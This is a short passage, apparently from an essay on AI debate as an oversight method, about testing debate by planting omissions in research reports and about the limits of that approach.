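Testers can partly make up for the lack of an answer key by planting faults. They could take a sound research report, remove one inconvenient result, and see whether debate leads the judge to notice the omission. They would also need debates about the unaltered report, to learn how often a critic persuades the judge that a sound report is misleading. But someone has to think of each fault before planting it, so testers would learn little about whether debate exposes faults that only a more capable debater would invent.
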